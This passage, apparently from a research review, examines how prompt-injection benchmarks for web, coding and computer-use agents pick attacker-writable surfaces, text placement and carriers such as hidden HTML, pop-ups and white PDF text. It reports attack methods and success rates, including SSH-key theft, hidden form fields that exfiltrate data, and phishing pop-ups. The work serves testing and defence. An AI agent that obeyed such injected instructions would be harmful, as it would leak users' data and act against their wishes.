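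The failure of the original attacks does not show that GitLab issues have become safe. In those tests, the user asked for a comment saying that someone was working on the issue, and the agent could write it without reading the description that held the injection. Nikolić and colleagues kept the 12 GitLab goals and still placed the injection in an issue, but they changed the user task so that the agent had to read the description and choose its comment according to whether the issue mentioned critical data loss.

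They also replaced the default issue title, "A note from a gentleman thief", with titles that suited the content, and wrote less conspicuous injections. For three of the goals, a second model revised the text in up to five rounds. The strengthened attacks succeeded in 17% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4 (with a reported uncertainty of 8 points), and the researchers describe this rate as a lower bound. They changed the task, title and text together, so it is unclear which change mattered most, but the result shows that a realistic surface is not enough if the user task lets the agent ignore it.

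WASP's attacker is believable because they can write only in issues, posts and comments, but a person with an ordinary GitLab account can write in other places too. Nikolić et al. describe a case in which the user asks the agent to add a colleague to a project, and the agent types the beginning of the colleague's user name into a search box. An attacker who has registered a name with the same beginning also appears in the results, and that name can contain misleading text. The researchers found this route by assuming that the attacker could dictate the answers of the model that reads the names, so the case is a reason to put user names on the list but not evidence that such a name would fool a model.

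### What third parties write on real pages

Benchmarks built on two or three sites can't show how often web pages contain places an attacker can write to. Villa and Tan took one page from each of 2,832 popular domains in Common Crawl, a public web archive, and as many pages from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks. A language model then labelled the parts of each page that came from members of the public, from hosted businesses such as marketplace sellers, or from external sources such as advertisers.

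This produced 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, or about 9 per page in the archive and 23 per page in the recorded tasks. Pages where people carry out tasks thus seem to contain more text from outsiders than typical archived pages. The averages may hide large differences between sites. They also depend on the labels assigned by the model, and the researchers had adjusted the model's instructions against pages they checked by hand.

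A web page is a tree of nested elements, and Villa and Tan counted how many pieces of untrusted content had a link, a button or a form field inside them. Only 1,086 did, or 1.2%. This figure doesn't measure how much of the content is dangerous. It matters because their defence decides whether the agent may use a button by examining only that button and the elements that enclose it, so a hostile review elsewhere on the page can't influence that decision.

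An ordinary agent has no such protection. It normally reads the whole page, so a review with no button can still tell the agent to press one elsewhere. In Villa and Tan's example, a product review instructs the agent to reset the user's password. Their measurement supports WASP's assumption that an outsider can usually add text to a page but can't add working controls. It doesn't cover how much of the untrusted text agents read or how often they follow it.

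An agent can also read a page's reviews without opening the page. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 plugins that website owners, often small businesses, use to add a chatbot to their site. The researchers found them on 10,417 sites in a web archive from August 2024 and on 17,474 in one from April 2025. Those counts include many chatbots that don't work. Of 200 sites the researchers checked, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

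Fifteen of the plugins can copy website content into a store, from which the chatbot retrieves relevant passages when a visitor asks a question. These plugins do not distinguish the owner's product descriptions from customers' reviews. In a manual check of randomly selected e-commerce sites, about 13% had already exposed their chatbot to third-party text. A customer of one of these sites can therefore write to the chatbot's context by posting a review. For the other sites, a test with an injected review would assume access that customers lacked at the time of the check, although a settings change could give it to them.

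The risk also depends on how the plugin inserts the text. Model providers let developers mark retrieved text as having low authority, but most of the plugins don't use these markings. In experiments based on the practices they observed, Kaya and colleagues found that injected instructions made the model do unauthorised tasks, such as writing code, in 25% to 100% of cases when the plugin ignored the markings and in 0% to 25% when it used them. An inventory should therefore record how the software presents each item to the model, since a test that presents a review as a properly marked tool result could understate the risk for these chatbots.

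### Advertisers, suppliers and compromised sites

A serious objection to limiting the attacker to a comment box is that many parties contribute to a modern web page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages and a median of 66 third parties per site among the top thousand sites. These third parties supply advertisements, scripts and embedded frames (separate documents shown inside the page, such as payment forms). About half of websites also display content they did not load themselves, because one supplier's code loads content from another.

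These figures count the parties that could become a route for an attack, whether or not they are hostile. An attacker still has to buy an advertisement, become a supplier or break into a supplier's systems. Villa and Tan's threat model also includes advertisements and embedded content, so the objection applies mainly to benchmarks as narrow as WASP.

Evtimov and colleagues' argument about the checkout page still needs an answer, because a script that runs with the shop's own authority can steal card numbers without an agent. Iqbal accepts this and considers only attacks that require the agent. Two kinds of access meet this condition. In one, the attacker controls some text but no code, for example a promotional note that an honest supplier's script copies into the page. In the other, the attacker runs code inside an embedded frame, where the browser prevents it from reading or changing the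 surrounding page. An agent that reads the frame's text and then acts on the surrounding page bypasses that restriction for the attacker.

The checkout argument applies only when the attacker wants something that visitors type into the page. The owner of a recipe site can't read a visitor's email, even with full control of the site, but an agent with access to both might. Whether whole-page control is too generous an assumption therefore depends on the attacker's goal, and a designer should ask whether the attacker could reach that goal without the agent.

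Nikolić and colleagues exclude hostile site owners for a different reason. They consider visiting a malicious site unsafe with or without their defence, and they cite an estimate that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, most of which belong to established organisations. This assumption is sensible for an agent that works on a fixed list of well-known sites, but much weaker for a research agent that opens whatever a search returns.

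Text from advertisers and suppliers is also hard to list correctly. When a third party's script writes text into the main page, the browser treats that text as the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, Iqbal recorded which script had created or changed each element, and found that the browser's standard method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site. A designer who sorts a page's content by the browser's record of its origin would therefore miss more than half of the third-party elements. Villa and Tan's count may also be too low, because their model had only the page's markup as input, and the markup doesn't always show that a supplier's script inserted the text.

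Some agents remove part of this attack surface. According to Iqbal, the agent in Google Chrome filters out frames that come from sites unrelated to the user's task, but not text that a script has written into the main page. Testing such an agent with an injection in an unrelated frame would measure the filter and provide little information about the model.

Iqbal also placed attacks on 1,091 saved copies of real pages, and 73.1% of the attacks succeeded against a conventional planner, the component that reads the page and proposes the agent's steps. This rate covers only planning on a single page, so it is not comparable with WASP's rate for completed attacks. It is still good evidence that benchmarks should have separate slots for third-party content, and the three in the table have few or none.

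### Files and program output

Coding agents read many things besides web pages, so Nguyen and colleagues criticise WASP for placing all its injections in page content. INFUSE adds injections in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and terminal output. It has 40 tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying an application, and 56 attack scenarios, including stealing credentials and creating an administrator's account. The agent works in an isolated container and issues one shell command at a time.

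INFUSE distinguishes text already in files when the agent starts from text that appears while it works, in program output, error messages or newly generated files. Nguyen and colleagues want to find out whether agents treat the results of their own commands differently from files they read. Agents might, because when a program stops and reports a missing package, the agent is supposed to act on the message, so an injected instruction there may look like part of the job.

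Across 19 models, the attack success rate averaged 19.6% when a language model judged the runs and 15.4% when code checked for specific evidence of the attack. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% under the language model judge. These averages combine attacks placed in files with attacks placed in program output, so they are not estimates for either placement alone.

Models that took more steps on the same kind of work with no attacker present tended to have higher attack success rates (correlation about 0.50). This fits the idea that an agent that reads more gives the attacker more openings. But Nguyen and colleagues found no such relation within individual models, so the correlation may come from other differences between models.

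Unlike most benchmarks, INFUSE records the surface through which each injection arrived, but the designer still has to work out who could have written to that surface. In one of its examples, a comment in a training script tells the agent to upload a private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines. If the script belongs to the user's own project, the attacker must be a colleague or someone whose change a maintainer accepted. If the user downloaded the project from a stranger, the stranger could easily have written the comment.

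Program output needs even more care, because its single row in the table covers attackers with very different powers. The author of a software package can make it print anything during installation. A stranger can sometimes get text into the output without changing any code. For example, a web server's log may record the addresses that visitors request, so an agent that reads the log to diagnose a fault will also read any text a stranger put in an address.

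A package author whose code runs on the user's machine may be able to copy the SSH key directly, and then the injection adds nothing. That author needs the agent only if the package runs under tighter restrictions than the agent does. Someone who can write only a log line has no code on the machine, so they do need the agent. A test of outside authors should therefore place its program-output injections in logs and error messages that repeat a stranger's input.

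## Choosing the position of the injected text

After listing the writable surfaces, the designer still has to choose which one gets the injected text in each run, and whether to put the text at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. These choices can change the measured attack success rate even when the wording is identical and the agent reads all of it.

*Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this across many more surfaces than earlier work, which had mostly varied the position within one web page or file. Its three test environments cover coding, tool use and office workflows, with 30 user tasks, 24 attacker goals and 36 surfaces in total. The 19 coding surfaces are files. The 13 tool-use surfaces come from AgentDojo and include reviews, web pages, calendar entries and emails. The four workflow surfaces are a GitHub comment, a Slack message, a team wiki page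 and an issue-tracker ticket.

To compare surfaces, the researchers combined short tasks into long ones so that the agent would read several surfaces in one run. Each coding task joins two to five existing programming exercises, and each tool-use task joins six to eight AgentDojo tasks. To find files that the agent reliably opens, they ran each coding task three times without an attack and kept the files it read every time.

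They then placed the same text at the start, middle or end of one surface at a time, and used scripts to check whether the attacker's goal had been achieved. A run counted only if the injected text appeared word for word in what the agent had retrieved. The success rates are therefore conditional on the agent retrieving the text, and an unopened file does not count as a failed attack.

### The same text in different places

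On average, GPT-5.4 followed injected instructions 2.6 times as often when they were in a README or TODO file as when they were in a code or data file. The table gives its rates for four of the seven coding goals. For the other three, its rate was at most 2% wherever the instructions were placed.

| Surface | List all the project's files | Add code open to database attacks | Copy the system's account file | Write a biased selection function |
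|---|---|---|---|---|
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the first two goals. Without them, the simple average is 2.1% for the two documentation files and 2.6% for code and data files. For the biased function, code files had the highest rate. Listing files and adding a database helper resemble ordinary setup work that a README might ask for, which may explain why they succeeded in documentation files. A designer therefore can't assume that the worst surface for one goal is also the worst for another.

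In the tool-use tests, GPT-4o followed injected text in web pages and reviews in 55% to 64% of runs, depending on which AgentDojo setting the goal came from. For emails, the range was 19% to 36%. A test that injected text only into email bodies would have made this model look considerably safer than it was on the web.

The position within a surface mattered too. GPT-4o's rate in the tool-use tests was 39.5% with the text at the start, 40.1% in the middle and 51.2% at the end. GPT-5.4's rate in the workflow tests rose from 2.3% at the start to 5.7% at the end. In the coding tests, the rate was almost the same at the start (12.6%) and the end (13.0%).

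Guo and colleagues suggest that text at the end works better because it is closest to the agent's next action. To test whether reading order also matters, they had GPT-5.4 read the four surfaces in one workflow task in all 24 possible orders, for 1,440 runs in total. The injection succeeded in 6.8% of runs when the agent read the injected surface first and 4.9% when it read that surface last, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. This doesn't rule out their explanation, because an agent normally chooses an action after each tool result. The end of that result is the newest text at that moment, whatever the agent reads later.

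The same check also shows that the differences between surfaces can be small. Slack had the highest rate, 6.9%, and the issue tracker the lowest, 1.4%, and even their uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

The researchers also appended the injected text to the description of the tool that runs commands. GPT-5.4 then copied the account file in every run, compared with 17% of runs when the text was in the README. The 100% rate applies only when the attacker is a tool provider.

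### Different models, different weak spots

The most effective surfaces for injection varied between models. In the tool-use tests, GPT-4o was most susceptible to text in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to text in cloud documents and calendar entries. In the coding tests, Gemini opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of runs, compared with 77% to 88% for code and data files. It often followed the injected text when it did open them, but there were very few such runs. An attacker who could choose only one file would probably do better with one that Gemini normally reads.

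The study provides little evidence about placement for the most resistant models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had overall attack success rates between 0% and 2.6% in every environment, so there are almost no successes to compare. The detailed results for the tool-use tests come from the much older GPT-4o because GPT-5.4's overall rate in those tests was only 0.3%.

A near-zero success rate can also result from weak wording. In a separate tool-use test on GPT-5.4, three stock texts failed in every case, while text from an attacker model trained against GPT-4o succeeded in 10 of 30 cases at the same placements. To compare placements on a resistant model, a designer therefore needs wording that works at least some of the time.

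Most failed injections did not trigger a refusal. In the tool-use tests, GPT-4o ignored the injected text in 81.3% of failures and refused in 0.7%. GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8% and refused in 33.2%. A failed injection in one position is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised an attack and would recognise it in another position.

### How far the placement results carry over

The long tasks probably lower the rates. In an additional coding test, GPT-5.4's average rate was 23.8% for single exercises and 10.7% for tasks that combined four or five. Documentation remained the more effective surface at every length, so the comparison between surfaces seems to depend less on task length than the rates do.

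The instructions for the coding tasks are a more serious problem. They begin by telling the agent to list the project's files and skim the relevant ones, including any setup notes, requirements and documentation. This makes the agent more likely to read the injected text, an effect that can be removed by counting only the runs in which it did. But because the user has told the agent to learn from the documentation, the agent may also give it more authority than it would if the user had simply asked for a bug fix.

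The README and TODO files are at the top level of the combined project, while the code and data files are in folders for the individual exercises. The researchers grouped plain-text and Markdown files inside those folders with the data files, so the documentation group contains only top-level files. The 2.6-fold difference may therefore partly reflect where a file is in the project rather than its type.

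Many of the detailed comparisons depend on a few runs. Ten workflow tasks and three positions give 30 runs for each surface and goal, if each combination ran once. When the goal was to record a false cause for a fault, GPT-5.4's rate was 7% for Slack and 3% for GitHub, which would be a difference of one run.

### When the injected text replaces what the user needs

A slot can also damage the test if the text injected there replaces information that the agent needs. This happens in some AgentDojo tasks, such as the bill payment described earlier.

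Bhagwatkar and colleagues show two runs. In the first, which used the original slot, the benchmark had deleted the bill's details. The agent made a small payment to the attacker and then asked the user for the missing details. In the second, which used the repaired slot, the bill remained intact above the injected text, and the agent paid the attacker and then paid the bill. The attack succeeded in both runs, but the user's task failed only in the first.

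If the injected text destroys data that a user task needs, it lowers utility under attack, which is the share of user tasks an agent completes while injected text is present. This happens even if the agent resists every injection. Readers often attribute a fall in this figure to the attack succeeding or to a side effect of a defence. A filter that removes the injected text can't restore the lost data, so readers may blame the filter for a failure it didn't cause.

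Bhagwatkar and colleagues repaired the slots and corrected scoring rules that were too strict. Under one rule, the agent failed if a colleague received an extra message, such as one caused by the injection, along with the requested summary. With both changes, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%, while its attack success rate barely changed, as reported earlier. Without any attack, its utility was 83.02% in the original benchmark and 81.97% in the revised one. The apparent loss of utility from the attack therefore fell from about 22 percentage points to about 10.

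The figures do not separate the effect of the slots from the effect of the scoring. The largest gain, from 65.08% to 84.76%, was in the Slack setting. The message-counting rule comes from that setting, so scoring may account for much of the gain.

The repairs also removed most of a defence's apparent benefit to the user's task. The filter on tool replies raised GPT-4o's utility under attack by about 7 points in the original benchmark, but by only 0.4 points in the revised one. The filter still stopped the stock attack.

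A designer can avoid the slot fault by adding the injected text to the existing content and leaving that content intact. A simple check is to replace the injected text with harmless filler of the same length and run the user tasks again. If utility falls, the slot is causing the damage.

### Location and form on a web page

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also replaces existing text with the injection. The benchmark has 630 cases on copies of six well-known sites. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks an injected button or link that leads to the attacker's site. Across six models from 2025, the average attack success rate was 25%.

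Most cases use one fixed location per site, but the researchers compared four locations on the copy of LinkedIn. The user asked about a job candidate, for instance which countries he could work in. Three open-weight models clicked in 52% of cases when the injection was in the "About" section of his profile, and in 29% when it was in the recommendations. The rate was 9% when the injection was in his post in the main feed and 4% when it was in an unrelated post. When the user told the agent to check the "About" section, the rate there rose to 59% and the other rates fell.

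The figures for individual models do not match these averages, so the exact rates are doubtful. The ranking of positions is more reliable, since the "About" section had the highest rate in five of the six within-model comparisons. The rates also cover all runs, including any in which the agent never read the injected text, so they depend on both how often the agent read the text and how it responded.

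Replacing the original text may have made the "About" section look more dangerous than it is. The agent goes there to find an answer, and if the injection has replaced that answer, a button offering access to the content looks like the way to get it. Something similar happened on the copy of a food-delivery site, where injected text filled several review slots. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mistook the text for a notice blocking the reviews and clicked to get past it. Korgul and colleagues did not test a version that kept the original text, so the size of this effect is unknown.

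The form of the injection also made a large difference. A controlled test on the copy of Gmail used one user task and 35 pairs of injections, each with a button version and a link version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B each clicked 46% of the buttons and 6% of the links. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% of the buttons and 9% of the links.

However, an ordinary user can rarely add a working button to someone else's site. An attacker can email a link styled to look like a button, but TRAP's agents read a text description of the page, where it would normally still appear as a link. The button results therefore apply better to an attacker who controls the page's code than to one who can only write a comment or an email.

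### Four ways to choose positions

A designer can choose positions by hand, at random, with a language model, or with a frequency prior, which ranks surfaces by how often attacks succeeded there in earlier runs. The best method depends on what the test is meant to measure.

| Method | What it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | Testing a known concern, or comparing versions of an agent on the same slot | The chosen slot may be unusually weak or strong |
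| At random, from places the attacker can write to | Estimating the average rate over those places | Real attackers may strongly prefer some of them |
| Ranking by a model | Searching an unfamiliar site for a strong attack | Different agents get different slots, which makes them hard to compare |
| Frequency prior | Running a strong attack repeatedly at low cost | The ranking may not hold for another model or goal |

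*MUZZLE*, by Syros, Rose and colleagues, automates the choice of position for web agents. The system runs the agent on the user task and records which parts of each page the agent encounters. A language model ranks those parts by how visible they are to the agent, what access an attacker would need and how much text would fit. The system inserts a placeholder in the best-ranked part and runs the task again to find where the placeholder appears in the agent's context. It then writes injected text for that spot.

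If the attack fails, another model examines the run. If the agent saw the text and ignored it, the system rewrites the text. If the text never reached the agent or was cut off, the system tries placing it in the next part of the page.

On copies of a code-hosting site, a forum and a classified-ads site, the system was most successful with injections in comments and replies. New forum posts mostly failed because other posts quickly buried them and the agent never saw them. The difference therefore reflects exposure and doesn't show that the model is more likely to follow instructions in replies than in posts.

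Syros and colleagues also compared their ranking with simpler methods. The attacker's goal was to add an unauthorised collaborator to a code repository, and they ran a GPT-4o agent five times for each combination of method and wording. With text written for the situation, the ranked slots gave two complete successes, while random slots and a fixed slot in the issue title gave none.

This result is limited evidence about placement. The random method chose from all interactive parts of the page, including buttons and links, and the attacker usually couldn't edit the part it chose. The fixed method failed because every text was too long for the title. The ranking helped by avoiding these unusable positions. A designer could do the same by sampling only from the surface inventory and checking length limits first.

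The researchers also report complete success in 86.7% of runs for MUZZLE's attacks and 20% for WASP's fixed template. The two kinds of attack differ in both wording and position, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement.

Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rank a set of usable placements for each case and compared its ranking with a frequency prior. In the tool-use tests, the prior succeeded on the first attempt in 53% of cases and GPT-5.4's choice in 42%. The two did about equally well in the coding tests, and in the workflow tests GPT-5.4 did better at some numbers of attempts. A model may therefore be more useful for finding places that an attacker can use than for predicting which of them will work best.

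The prior also did better than random choice. With a stock text always placed at the end of the surface, switching from a random surface to the prior's top-ranked one raised GPT-4o's conditional success rate from 25.6% to 34.7% on new attacker goals and from 38.8% to 77.1% on new user tasks. The larger gain is based on 24 test cases that appear to come from only two user tasks, each paired with 12 goals.

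Better wording, by contrast, helped more on new goals than on new tasks. With the surface still chosen by the prior, replacing the stock text with text from a trained attacker model raised the rate from 34.7% to 62.7% on new goals, but only from 77.1% to 81.8% on new tasks. For a worst-case test, a designer should therefore try to improve both the wording and the choice of surface.

If the designer picks the placement with the highest success rate, the runs used to pick it will exaggerate that rate. Suppose 12 placements all have a true success rate of 10% and each gets 30 runs. The best of them will show a rate of about 20% on average, by chance. The designer should choose the placement on one set of runs and measure its success rate on another, preferably with user tasks that weren't used to choose it.

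## Testing hidden text, images and pop-ups

An injection can't work, wherever it is placed, if the agent's software discards it before the model reads it. A person visiting a web page sees the rendered page, but an agent may receive the page's code, its text alone, a screenshot or some combination of these. The same injection can therefore reach one agent but not another.

### What the agent receives from a page

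Raw HTML is a web page's source code. It contains the visible words, but also programmers' comments, text the page doesn't display, and attributes, which are settings attached to elements such as images and form fields. Extracted text is what remains after software removes the code. The accessibility tree is an outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers, listing each button, link and field with its name and function. A screenshot is a picture of what the browser is displaying.

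*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents often combine structured text with screenshots, because real HTML is long and noisy and the layout conveys much of a page's meaning. The software may also filter the HTML first, or crop the screenshot and number the clickable items.

The table shows which carriers (the forms in which an attacker can deliver the text) normally reach each kind of input. The software around a particular agent can change any entry.

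| Carrier | Raw HTML | Extracted text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| White or tiny text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not legibly |
| Text that the page's styling switches off | Yes | Depends on the extractor | No | No |
| Attribute, such as an image's text description | Yes | Depends on the extractor | Yes, if it names or describes the element | No |
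| Words drawn inside an image | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pop-up made of page text | Yes, once its script has run | Yes, once its script has run | Yes, while open | Yes, while open |
| White text in a PDF | Not applicable | Yes | Depends on the viewer | No |

A test must pass the injection through the same software that feeds the deployed agent. Suppose a benchmark gives the model raw HTML with a hostile comment in it, but the deployed agent works from screenshots. Any success the benchmark records overstates the agent's vulnerability, because the comment could never reach the deployed agent. If the benchmark instead gives the model extracted text, it understates the agent's vulnerability to instructions drawn inside images, which will fail every time in the test but might work well against the deployed agent.

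The input format can affect whether an injection succeeds, even when the injected text reaches the model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports that injections taken from web pages succeeded in up to 8% of cases when small models received plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when larger models received structured HTML. The paper attributes the difference to plain text removing the structural clues that a passage was hidden. But the models also differed in size, so the format may account for only part of the gap.

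### A hidden form field

*EIA*, short for Environmental Injection Attack (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024), shows how much can depend on a single stage of the input. The paper tested SeeAct, a web agent that works in two stages. In the first, the model receives only a screenshot and describes the next action in words, such as typing the recipient's name. In the second, it also receives the page's HTML elements and selects the one to use.

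In the most successful version, the attacker's page contained a transparent copy of a real form field, with an instruction in a label attribute to enter the information there. One second after the agent stopped typing, a script sent the text to the attacker, then deleted the copy so that the agent could continue with the user's task.

The researchers tested the attack on 177 steps from recorded web tasks that involved personal details. The agent, running on GPT-4V, typed the details into the copied field in 70% of steps when it was directly above the real field, but in 4% when it was at the bottom of the page. Warnings in the system prompt made almost no difference.

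The attack never succeeded when the goal was to steal the user's whole request. SeeAct decides what to type in its first stage, and the transparent field had not visibly changed the screenshot. When Liao and colleagues made the injected text faintly visible, at 20% opacity, the success rate with GPT-4V rose from 0% to as much as 16%. It stayed at zero for two open-weight models, which they attribute to the models' weaker ability to read text in images and follow instructions.

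The attacker in this study is either a dishonest developer of the site or someone who has tampered with a software library the site uses. Both have the full control of the page that the WASP researchers objected to. Liao and colleagues accept that ordinary web attacks can collect details typed into a form. Those attacks can't collect the user's full request, because the user gives it to the agent and never types it into the page. The 16% result is therefore better evidence of the risk that agents add than the more striking 70% result.

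### Pop-ups

Pop-ups are visible, so they can also reach agents that work only from screenshots. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added clickable pop-ups to tasks from two existing benchmarks, one for desktop software and one for websites. Some agents received only a screenshot, while others received a screenshot with numbered items and the accessibility tree.

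On average across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one was present. The click had no further effect, so the study measured distraction rather than harm.

The researchers suggest that an attacker could buy an advertisement, exploit a flaw that lets them run scripts on the site, or email a clickable image. These routes give very different amounts of control, and someone who buys one advertising slot would have much less than the attacker had in the test. There, a pop-up appeared whenever the screen had room for one, and its text included a reference to the user's task and the pop-up's position on the screen.

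The effect of a pop-up's wording depended on the agent's input. In the desktop tasks, replacing the reference to the user's task with a generic virus warning lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4 Turbo only from 93.3% to 90.0% when the model worked from screenshots alone. When it also had the accessibility tree, the rate fell from 91.8% to 58.3%. The researchers suspect that safety training on text made the model less likely to act on the warning when it also arrived as text.

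For the agent with both inputs, removing the pop-up's text description lowered the rate from 91.8% to 68.1%, although the picture stayed the same. A test that adds a pop-up to the screenshot but not to the accessibility tree could therefore understate the risk for such an agent.

The percentage of steps with a click can also understate how many tasks were affected. When GPT-4 Turbo received a warning at every step and the pop-up was reworded, it clicked in only 10.4% of steps but at least once in 44% of tasks. The percentage of tasks is more useful if a single click can install malware.

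LoginTrap measures whether an attack leads to a harmful outcome, which is the agent entering sensitive information on a login page run by the attacker. Guo, Zhang and colleagues cloned real web pages and added a pop-up that presented logging in as necessary to use the page. The pop-up had a close button and a link to the attacker's login page.

LoginTrap's average success rate was 86% across the models tested and 79% across different agent designs. The 2024 study also reported 86%, but the match is a coincidence because that study counted steps with a click, while LoginTrap counted attacks that led to disclosure. The LoginTrap attacker doesn't know the user's task but controls everything on the cloned page. The rates therefore apply only to agents already on a phishing site and don't measure how often agents reach one.

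### Visible injections by model and platform

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of results on visible injections in this section. Its 306 cases use imitations of five services. The injection appears in a pop-up on the copies of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, as a chat message on Messenger, and as an email in the mailbox.

The researchers tested browser agents, which act only within a browser, and computer-use agents, which can also open files and run commands on the machine. The percentages below are the share of attacks completed, averaged over three runs. Three language models judged each case by majority vote, and their verdicts on completion matched human labels 95% of the time.

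| Agent and model | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Computer-use: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Browser: GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Browser: GPT-4o | 87.7% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Browser: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
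| Browser: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Browser: Llama 4 Maverick | 73.7% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| Browser: DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

Cao and colleagues say that their attacker doesn't need to break into any platform, because sellers control their own shop pages and anyone can send an email. This is convincing for the last two columns, but a marketplace seller can't normally open a pop-up over the page. The attacks in the first three columns therefore require an advertiser with unusual freedom or someone who controls the site. For an outside attacker, GPT-5's 50.0% on email is much more relevant than its 96.5% on the Amazon copy.

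The table is less useful for comparing the two kinds of agent because they ran different test cases, and many of the computer-use cases required access to files or commands on the machine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed far fewer attacks as a computer-use agent on the Amazon copy, but far more on Messenger. Cao and colleagues credit the lower rates to defences that Anthropic built into its computer-use software, but the difference in test cases may also have contributed.

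The table also does not isolate the effect of images. The injected words were in the pages' HTML too, so an agent that reads HTML could receive them as text. To test whether an agent follows instructions in images, a designer would have to draw the words inside an image and leave them out of the HTML and the image's text description.

The user's request also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when the user asked for replies to emails, but in only 17% when the user asked for a summary. Writing replies already involves sending messages, which may have made the injected request seem like part of the job. A test that only asks for summaries could make a visible injection look much weaker than it would be against an assistant that answers email.

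All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for current systems.

### White text in PDFs

Hidden text is particularly easy to overlook in documents because the person who opens the file and the agent that processes it often receive different content. Software that extracts a PDF's text normally discards colour and size, so white text becomes indistinguishable from the rest.

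Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, compared injections added to a PDF as visible text with injections added as white, one-point text. One agent extracted the text and saved a summary in shared memory, and a second agent read the summary and sent a report. The injected text included a unique marker, and the attack counted as successful if the marker appeared in anything the second agent sent.

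According to the paper's abstract, invisible text matched or exceeded the success rate of visible text. Each model had three runs with each type of text. The attack succeeded in every run against DeepSeek's chat model and in none against Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Against GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in one of three runs with invisible white text and in none with visible text, so the claim that invisible text exceeded visible text rests on a single run.

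Position may also explain the result of that run, because the extraction software put the white text before the document's abstract, whereas the visible text came at the end. Wang and Zhang suggest that the early position made GPT-4o-mini more likely to comply. A fair comparison would adjust the PDFs so that both texts appear at the same point in the extracted text, then run each version many more times.

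The criterion for success is also generous, because a report sent to the right person would count as a success if it merely repeated the marker from the document.

The study does show that white text can pass through ordinary extraction software and affect what an agent does. But an injection can fail even when the software extracts it. In a small pilot, Wang and Zhang put the injection in the PDF's keyword and subject fields, and it failed in all four runs with each of three models.

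A filter, like the agent, can fail to detect that text is hidden. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden injections in PDFs, tested the detector PromptGuard on extracted text, without information about how the page looks. A detector used this way can flag suspicious wording, but it can't detect that the words were white. A test of hidden-text detection has to give the detector both the extracted text and the page's appearance.

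### Hidden text on realistic pages

Ordinary web pages are full of hidden text unrelated to any attack, such as programmers' comments, descriptions for screen readers and invisible form fields that carry security codes. A detector that treats hidden text as suspicious may do well on simple test pages but badly on real ones.

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 14,719 harmless and hostile HTML samples, based on anonymised pages and other tool results recorded by a browser agent with millions of users. The samples include distractors, harmless elements that resemble an injection in structure or wording. The threat model covers both people who control a whole site and people who can only post on one.

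The benchmark measures whether detectors recognise the injections, so its figures aren't attack success rates. The researchers tested more than 20 models as detectors and reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on hostile pages and the accuracy on harmless pages. Balanced accuracy fell from 90.2% with no distractors to 81.2% with three, and adding more made little further difference.

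If a detector screens the deployed agent's input, testing on clean pages will tend to make the detector look better than it is. The detector may miss an injection, or it may block an ordinary page and stop the agent from doing its job. A test of the whole system should include harmless pages with hidden elements so that both errors show up.

The detectors also recognised injections in hidden elements more easily than injections in visible text. Injections in rewritten page footers and table cells were the hardest to recognise. This suggests that hiding the text can work against the attacker. However, the hidden versions inserted fixed text, while a language model rewrote the visible passages to fit the rest of the page, so the visible injections may have been harder to detect because they were better written.

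In a separate comparison, wording did affect balanced accuracy, which was 84.9% for explicit commands and 74.6% for language designed to blend in with the page. A test of the effect of hiding should therefore keep the wording the same and change only whether the text is visible.

### Turning text into an image before the model reads it

Showing an agent text as an image can also serve as a defence. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called Pictionary, which turns every tool result into a picture of black text on a white background but leaves the user's request and the system prompt as text. The model can still read the result, but seems less likely to follow instructions in it.

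The researchers first checked this preference for text with harmless requests. They gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and the other in an image. For example, one instruction might ask the model to write about a cat and the other to write about a dog. The models followed the text instruction between 2 and 300 times as often as the one in the image. When they received only one instruction, they nearly always followed it, even if it was in an image, which shows that they could read the images.

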